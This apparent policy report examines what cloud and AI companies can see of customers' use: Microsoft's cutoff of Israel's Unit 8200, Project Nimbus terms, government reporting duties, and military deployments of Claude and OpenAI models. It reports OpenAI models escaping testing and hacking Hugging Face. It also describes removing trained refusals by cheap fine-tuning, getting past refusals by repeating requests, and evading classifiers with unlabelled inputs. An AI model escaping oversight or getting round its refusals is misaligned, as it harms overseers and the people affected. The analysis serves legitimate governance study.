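Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the August story. By then the unit had reportedly moved its data out of the Netherlands. The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites the Guardian's report that the data went to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Neither AWS nor the military responded to requests for comment. In *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, Fabian reports that military officials said the unit had backed everything up and lost nothing. A company could avoid such a delay by suspending customers as soon as it opens an investigation, but it would sometimes cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

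The military kept its access to other Microsoft services, and Smith said that the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft continued to investigate its Israeli subsidiary. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published in the Israeli business newspaper Globes on 11 May 2026, linked the departure of the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, to that investigation. A Microsoft team had arrived several weeks earlier to examine the department that sold to the Ministry. The team summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the Ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took temporary charge of the Israeli business.

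Globes relied partly on an unnamed source in the software market, and Microsoft declined to respond to its report. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) gives a different impression. It praises Haimovich's record and announces that he will begin a new career in technology and AI. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) repeated that he had left because of the investigation, but also reported that he had temporarily gone to run the French branch, which does not fit the newspaper's earlier account.

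Globes also reported in May that the investigation had gone beyond Unit 8200 and found usage that Microsoft considered a violation of its terms. Microsoft's final summary does not mention this or the departures. The Ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Military computing units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

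### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google supply the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract awarded in 2021. Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply. But contract documents and an internal email seen by The Intercept (2024) showed that the project runs under "adjusted" terms that Google and the government drew up together.

The adjusted terms reportedly deny Google and Amazon the power that Microsoft used. In an October 2025 investigation republished by The Wire, an Indian news site, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use violates the companies' terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According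 to a Finance Ministry analysis, the government may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

If the leaked terms are accurate, Google could not disable the storage without breaching the contract, even if a review like Covington's found the same kind of evidence. The companies reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted these conditions.

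Another reported clause in the Nimbus contract would require the cloud company to alert Israel if a foreign court ordered it to hand over Israel's data and forbade it to tell Israel. The company would send the alert as a payment based on the dialling code of the country that received the data. It would pay 1,000 shekels for the United States (code 1) or 3,900 for Italy (code 39). If the order prevented it from revealing even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels. A prosecutor secretly investigating how the military used the cloud could therefore lose that secrecy within 24 hours.

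Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations, and Google said any suggestion that it had evaded its legal duties was false. Neither company answered when asked whether it had used the code. The Finance Ministry said the claim that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless.

Google anticipated some of these problems before it won the contract. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from early 2021, which predicted that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. Clearances may have hampered an investigation at Microsoft, but Google expected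 such restrictions from the start.

Before signing, Google commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, which advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google has not published the review, and the advice became public only through the leaked report. In 2025 the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how the group checks whether customers' surveillance or military uses contribute to human rights abuses. Neither Google nor Amazon appears to have published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of its cloud.

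Amazon's spokesperson said in 2025 that the company did not have "visibility into" its customers' workloads. In November 2026 the Guardian published documents showing that the Israeli military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). The military had told Amazon about this use, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026). If so, Amazon could learn what the files were for without opening them.

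### Did enforcement depend on the leaks?

EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that Microsoft's actions show that a company can enforce its own human rights standards, even if incompletely, and that Google and Amazon should do the same. Microsoft acted against an important customer without reading any of the customer's files. The decision could have been expensive, because in 2023 Microsoft had expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

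IHRB accepts that Microsoft's steps were meaningful but points out that they were prompted by outside journalism and the legal review that followed. The chronology supports this, since Unit 8200 reportedly began using Azure for the calls in 2022 and Microsoft therefore held years of billing records and emails before it acted. The AP had already linked Azure to mass surveillance in February 2025, but the first review found no breach. The August report specified the kind of data and the country where it was stored, which investigators could check against storage records. Business records are probably much better for testing a specific allegation than for discovering misuse, because large storage bills are normal for a cloud company's biggest customers.

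Leaks were therefore essential to detection in this case, although they would have achieved less if Microsoft had signed terms like those reported for Nimbus. They are also an unreliable way to find misuse. The phone call project involved intelligence officers and Microsoft engineers over several years, and some people in the unit disliked storing sensitive material abroad. Microsoft employees also had a vocal protest movement. Fewer people would be able to expose a small team that rented an ordinary amount of storage.

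Microsoft's anonymous reporting portal could bring in a similar tip earlier, without a journalist. It would help least with employees who hold foreign security clearances, because they might commit a crime by using it. Legal duties to report certain customers to governments could also produce leads.

*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) argues that a technology company's refusal to serve a security agency is an unusually important check on surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs often defer to such agencies. Berger also questions how well placed companies are to make these judgments, and calls for clear public policies on what they will refuse to support. If companies often cut agencies off, he expects some governments to avoid relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. An agency that moved its surveillance archive to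 its own data centre would no longer create storage records at a cloud company that an employee could leak or a law firm could examine.

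## What must cloud and model companies report to governments?

Microsoft chose to publish its findings on the Israeli military's use of Azure. Few current reporting laws would have required it to tell a government. Such laws can create three separate duties: to know who a customer is, to report large or suspicious use of computing, and to report serious incidents.

| Duty | Law today | Proposed, dropped or pending |
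|---|---|---|
| Know the customer | Since November 2026, US export rules make chip exporters and foreign data centres check who owns large customers | A 2024 US proposal covered every foreign customer of American cloud hosts |
| Report use of computing | The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks if a model passes 10²⁵ training operations | The same US proposal required reports on foreign customers' large training runs |
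| Report incidents | The EU and California require it of some developers; New York will from January 2027 | OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law |

### Identity checks and large training runs

A know-your-customer check confirms who a customer is and, if it is a company, who owns it. President Trump ordered such checks for American cloud hosts in January 2021 (Executive Order 13984) because foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110) added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to these two orders.

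The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required cloud hosts to verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details and network addresses. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the host would have had 15 days to report it. The duties would also have extended to foreign resellers, and the Commerce Secretary could have exempted some hosts or restricted customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

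Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for a large model at 10²⁶ operations. The government would therefore have learned from a report that somebody was building a powerful model, but not how anyone used a finished one. A foreign intelligence unit that rented a model to translate intercepted phone calls would have had to identify itself to the host, but could then have used the translations for anything without triggering a report.

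Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, but left his own order in place. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, and the Department does not appear to have finalised it since.

Lennart Heim and colleagues made the broader case for such duties in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that hosts are well placed to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Hosts can secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers tell a regulator and cut off those who break the rules. They can also use the billing records and technical measurements they already have to estimate how much computing a job consumed and whether it was training or inference, without reading the customer's data.

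Heim and colleagues acknowledge that closer checks would conflict with customers' privacy and trade secrets, and that the scheme would need other countries to join. The scheme also has a more basic limit, because measurements of computing use, like other metadata, rarely show what a customer is using a model for.

### Renting chips that a customer may not buy

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years it let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

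In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warned that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which had built their compliance systems around the old interpretation of the controls. The research institute IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared.

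The Bureau of Industry and Security then acted under its existing powers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, while the Bureau still takes comments. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

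The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the training reports proposed in 2024 would have. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across data centres networked to work as one, so a customer cannot avoid the rule simply by spreading its work over several sites.

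This restriction is based mainly on ownership, but one exception depends on end use. A data centre needs no licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed. A host that relies on this exception must find out what its customer is running or take the customer's word for it.

The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and appears to leave out data centres in the United States. A bill introduced in June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Companies may want explicit permission because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids them to volunteer customers' records to the government, with exceptions such as life-threatening emergencies.

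### Which incidents companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, a breach of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Act's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for reporting.

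California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines reportable incidents more narrowly. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach but allows less time to report. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

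| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

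None of these laws treats a customer's forbidden use as an incident in itself. Anthropic banned the missile developers in Yemen before their work was known to have hurt anybody, so it probably had no duty to report them under any of the three laws. It voluntarily passed on what it knew. The same is true of the virologists' covert platform.

These laws would be hard to apply to the translated phone call, even if it led to a deadly strike. The EU's definition includes indirect harm, but the Act's military exclusion could still apply. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. In any case, a provider that had seen only the translation would not know that anyone had died.

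Even a real attack can fall outside the definition. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. State senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

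China comes closer to requiring companies to report forbidden use. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal to act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. But Chinese law also makes much political speech illegal, so the same rule could require providers to report dissidents as well as bomb-makers.

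### What companies share voluntarily

AI companies warn each other about some threats even though the law doesn't require it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help when a banned user moves to a competitor, as the Yemeni and Chinese users could have done.

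Companies' cooperation with governments has concentrated on testing the models themselves, before they have any customers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute test their models. According to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release.

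In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the companies will set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews. An outside reviewer might examine how well a company detects misuse, but that is very different from telling a government which customers have misused a model.

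### Lessons from bank reporting

Banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades. An American bank must generally file a suspicious activity report if a transaction of at least $5,000 appears to involve criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it from telling the customer.

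American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The authorities follow up on only a small share. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their reporting in 2017. Those banks reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports that year. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share held across all 19 banks, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators pursued about 10% of such reports in Europe.

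These figures understate the value of the reports, because investigators can search old ones when a name comes up years later. Banks also have an interest in showing that the system is wasteful. But the incentives encourage too many reports, since a regulator can fine a bank for missing a money launderer but will rarely punish it for reporting an innocent customer.

An AI provider under the same rules would probably report every alarm it could not quickly dismiss. In the earlier illustration, even the second stage of screening left about 120 alarms for every real case. An AI report might also include pages of somebody's private conversation instead of a list of payments. It would be better to require reports at a later stage, for example once staff had reviewed an account and banned it for weapons work. OpenAI made about 200 referrals to law enforcement in a quarter, which is few enough for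 officials to read.

The law would also have to settle whether companies must search for misuse or only report what they find. The US duty to report child sexual abuse material, for instance, does not require online services to look for it. This is partly because a court may treat a company that searches on the government's orders as a government agent, and the Constitution may require such an agent to get a warrant. But if companies only have to report what they find, a provider can reduce what it has to report by searching for less or keeping less text.

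### Cost, privacy and foreign clouds

Checking the identity of every foreign customer would be expensive for hosts, many of whose customers spend only a few dollars a month. A government can reduce the cost by requiring checks only on large customers, as the November rule does. This makes sense for controlling who trains powerful models, because training takes a great deal of computing. It is much less useful for finding forbidden uses of a finished model, since one person with an ordinary account can use the model to design a weapon or break into a network.

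Hosts also object that reports would breach customer confidentiality. This objection is weakest against reports on customers' identity, ownership and computing use, because hosts need most of this information for billing. It is much stronger against reports on suspicious use, which are hard to write without describing what the customer asked for.

Customers who dislike American reporting rules could move their business and records to a foreign cloud, out of reach of those rules. The 2024 proposal did not prevent this because it applied only to American hosts and their resellers. The November rule instead covers American chips, even those a foreign manufacturer has built into its own equipment. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales. These measures should discourage customers from leaving as long as foreign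 hosts need American chips, but they give Washington little leverage over a Chinese cloud that runs on Chinese chips.

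## Can a supplier see what happens inside a military's classified network?

Reporting laws help governments learn what companies' customers are doing. When the customer is the government's own military, the company is usually the one that lacks information, and secrecy laws can stop it from getting any.

In July 2025 the US Department of War signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In 2026 the Department set out to extend these deals to its classified networks.

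A supplier may know very little about what happens inside a military's classified network. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of that war.

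### Three arrangements

The Department used Claude on its classified systems through other companies' platforms. Anthropic told the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit that it could not monitor or disable Claude there, and could influence it only before delivery. For example, Anthropic trained special versions for national security customers because the ordinary ones may refuse to work with classified material.

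OpenAI announced a different arrangement on 28 February 2026. The Department may use OpenAI's models only through a cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers. OpenAI staff with security clearances also work with the Department. OpenAI wrote that this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

Google's contract reportedly gives the company no veto over lawful operations and obliges it to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

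| | Anthropic, through a partner | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | All lawful purposes, with named limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | Reportedly no veto over lawful operations |
| Who controls the filters during use | Not Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, which reportedly must adjust them on request |
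| What the supplier says it can see | Nothing directly | Enough to verify its red lines | No public account |

These descriptions may exaggerate the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had reason to stress how little it could see, while OpenAI was explaining to the public why its deal had more safeguards than Anthropic's.

### What can leave the network

On an air-gapped network, staff typically bring in a new model on approved storage media or through a one-way data transfer device. The model keeps the refusal behavior its provider trained into it. A classifier could also block requests there, but its alerts would stay on the network unless someone authorized to release them sent them out. Otherwise, the provider would not learn how often the model refused or which requests got past it.

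A provider can do more monitoring in a classified cloud, which is a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for the government, with no connection to the public internet. Staff with security clearances can run classifiers alongside the model and improve them when users find a way around them. But the provider's regular misuse team, working in an unclassified office, still cannot see how the model is used there.

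An integrator may also sit between the model's provider and the military. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US military, connects other companies' models to the customer's databases and screens. An officer might click a button labelled "summarise activity at this site", and the integrator's software would then write the prompt, attach the relevant intelligence reports and send everything to the model. The integrator would know which task the button was for. The provider would see at most the assembled text, and Anthropic would not see any of it.

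The provider can still ask the integrator what happened, but asking can be risky. According to media reports that Anthropic filed with the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad as a reason to doubt that the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Other suppliers are now likely to be more cautious about asking such questions.

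### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

OpenAI's classifiers can scan what users type and what the model answers, which could be enough to detect some breaches of the contract. The contract, as amended on 2 March, forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. A classifier might well flag a request for the movements of everyone on a list of American phone numbers.

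The classifier would be much less useful if the user supplied a table of phone locations without saying whose phones they were. It also could not distinguish deliberate tracking of Americans by the Department from accidental collection of their data, because the difference depends on orders and legal opinions that nobody has to include in the model's input.

The Department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This commitment is easier to check, because OpenAI should be able to see which organisations have accounts. But an officer elsewhere in the Department could paste in an intelligence agency's report. The translated phone call described earlier would also look as ordinary on a classified network as on a public one.

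Under the contract, the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The cited policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To identify a breach, a reviewer would therefore have to work out what the policy required for the particular weapon. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Department could not loosen this limit by rewriting the directive.

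OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, and the contract covers only the cloud. The argument is good for a drone that has lost its radio link and must choose a target alone, but weaker for a system in which the cloud model writes a list of targets and other software passes the coordinates to drones an hour later. The list would look like any other, and the classifier would not detect whether a person had approved it.

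Someone also has to read the alerts. OpenAI's announcement mentions cleared engineers and researchers "in the loop" but does not specify who receives an alert or what that person may do about it. A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but the government must also decide that their work requires access to the particular programme. So the Department could lawfully keep OpenAI's reviewers out of its most sensitive operations, unless the contract guarantees them access.

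Like Microsoft's cleared employees in Israel, an OpenAI engineer who found a breach might not be free to tell uncleared colleagues. OpenAI could obtain clearances for some executives, who could then decide whether to end the contract, which the company says it may do if the government violates the terms. But OpenAI might not be able to explain that decision to the public. Staff who merely object to an operation have no say in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the one on Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC account of a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt.

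The phrase "independently verify" is therefore too strong. OpenAI can probably check the text of requests without relying on the Department, which is considerably more than Anthropic says it could do. But OpenAI would still need the Department to tell it the purpose of a request or whether a human approved a strike, and everyone else would have to rely on what OpenAI reports.

### What the contract papers reveal

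OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February, included in the papers released to The Intercept, extended its deal to classified networks. It lets OpenAI place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. Engineers working beside the users could learn much more about the purpose of a request than a classifier could detect. However, their job is to help the military use the system, and the published text does not give them inspection duties.

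The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The section might give OpenAI strong powers to monitor use, or it might limit them. None of the papers released on Google and xAI contains such a section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments, so those companies may still have oversight.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that another clause, in a version of the contract labelled P00003, described "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003.

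OpenAI said the Department had proposed the wording in a draft, but OpenAI rejected it and the signed contract did not contain it. The government's lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew this within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. A Department spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and this one was not marked as a draft. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government has blacked out its text.

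The papers are good evidence that the Department wanted a model that rarely refused, and OpenAI's denial confirms this. The papers do not establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one. OpenAI said in its February announcement that it was not giving the Department models with their "guardrails off".

The clause matters because a trained refusal is one of the few safeguards that work on a network the supplier cannot see. Anthropic could not have detected a forbidden request on the Department's systems, but Claude might still have refused it. A supplier that removed most refusals from a model and then deployed it on an air-gapped network would have little except the contract to limit how the model was used.

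### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's restrictions applied from the start of its work with the Department. The company says the Department did not object to them at the time. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform, officials asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic offered to loosen its terms but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

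War Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to give way, and it refused. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The Department used two laws, so the case split in two:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, federal district court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Declined to suspend the designation under the second law, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
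| 27 August | Judge Lin | Struck down the first designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers, according to a CNN report that CDR Salamander (2026) quotes in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the first law, but held that the second, passed in 2018, was broader.

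If a model refuses a task in the middle of an operation, people may die, and a commander has no time to argue with it. The Pentagon can make this case even if Anthropic is loyal. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, argued more generally in its response to Lin's ruling that a supplier who can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the constitutional argument in a post quoted by MeriTalk, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, not to a technology company.

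Anthropic replied that its restrictions were contract terms and gave it no way to interfere. The Department tests each model before using it, a deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic offered contract language giving up any veto over operations. Amodei also told the Department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation. His statement is weak evidence, because Anthropic said it could not see the operations.

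According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority responded to the claim that Anthropic had no "kill switch" by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority could therefore accept that Anthropic was unable to reach a model already in use and still find a risk in the next version. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Defense News reported.

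This reasoning concerns the supplier's control over the model, not its knowledge of how the military uses it. A company can train a model to refuse a request without ever learning whether anyone made that request. The ruling therefore gives no reason to think Anthropic could have checked compliance with its restrictions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor openly enforcing limits on its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right about that risk, a supplier has a strong reason not to ask for monitoring rights.

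Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the docket summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

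The Department had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days of 6 March, or by 2 September. Yet reports that autumn conflicted on whether Claude was still running in Maven, the Palantir system that helps the US military find and select targets. According to Anthropic's description of its access, the company could not have checked for itself. It can be hard to tell from outside a classified network which model is running there, let alone what people use it for.

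### Who could check from the inside?

The government probably holds better records than any supplier could collect. After an army analyst gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, the US government adopted rules that require agencies to monitor what employees do on classified networks. The required tools can record keystrokes, capture screens and save the content of chats. Agencies use these records to catch leakers, but an investigator could also use them to connect a prompt to an officer, a mission and whatever the officer did with the answer. For example, the investigator could find out whether a translated phone call was used in a diplomatic warning or to add someone to a strike list.

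Collecting these records across the Department would still take a lot of work. When the D.C. Circuit considered whether Hegseth should have tried something milder than a total exclusion, it accepted that he could avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor.

The Department's inspector general is the obvious person to do such work because the office has cleared investigators and can demand documents. But the law allows the Secretary to stop an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence if he considers it necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress. In January 2025, Trump dismissed many inspectors general, including the Department's.

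Even an investigation that goes ahead may lack records. In 2025 the acting inspector general examined Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss airstrikes in Yemen. Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so investigators had to rely on the version published by The Atlantic, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. A military AI system on an official network should leave a much more complete record if officials set it up to do so.

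Congress can demand classified briefings, and its armed services and intelligence committees have cleared staff. Until 2029, the Department must also report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A language model that only suggests targets might not appear in those reports, because it is not a weapon. Members who learn of a problem in a classified briefing are also limited in what they can say about it publicly.

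An inspector general looks for illegality, waste and breaches of official policy, and so has little reason to enforce a supplier's rule against something the government can legally do. OpenAI's contract ties much of what it forbids to existing law and policy, so an inspector general might investigate a breach. But Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was meant to cover practices that the law still permits, so nobody inside government would have had a clear duty to enforce it.

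A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would create a new duty for AI suppliers to report to the Pentagon, which would help it manage the risks they pose. The Pentagon would not have to tell suppliers how it used their models, so the bill would not help them find out whether it had kept its promises.

A contract could partly address this by having a cleared auditor, such as the inspector general, check a sample of the logs each year against the agreed restrictions. The auditor could send the supplier an unclassified finding of compliant, not compliant or unable to determine. The supplier could use that finding to decide whether to renew, without learning anything about any operation. The Department would have to accept the risk of an embarrassing finding from an official it did not fully control, and the supplier would have to trust an auditor whom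 the president can dismiss.

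## What can be seen once model weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has them, whereas OpenAI at least knows that the Department of War is its customer. Some developers ask people to fill in a form before downloading, but users often repost the files without one. Anyone can then copy the files to a machine with no internet connection and run the model there for as long as they like.

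Users run a model by loading its weights into a separate program, such as the free tool Ollama. Nothing in the weights sends usage data to the developer, so the developer has no logs to check or accounts to suspend. It can delete its own copy from a download site but not copies held by others. In 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove all the copies.

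Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals, for example by training it a little further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. Sometimes refusals can be overcome without removing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

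### The hardware

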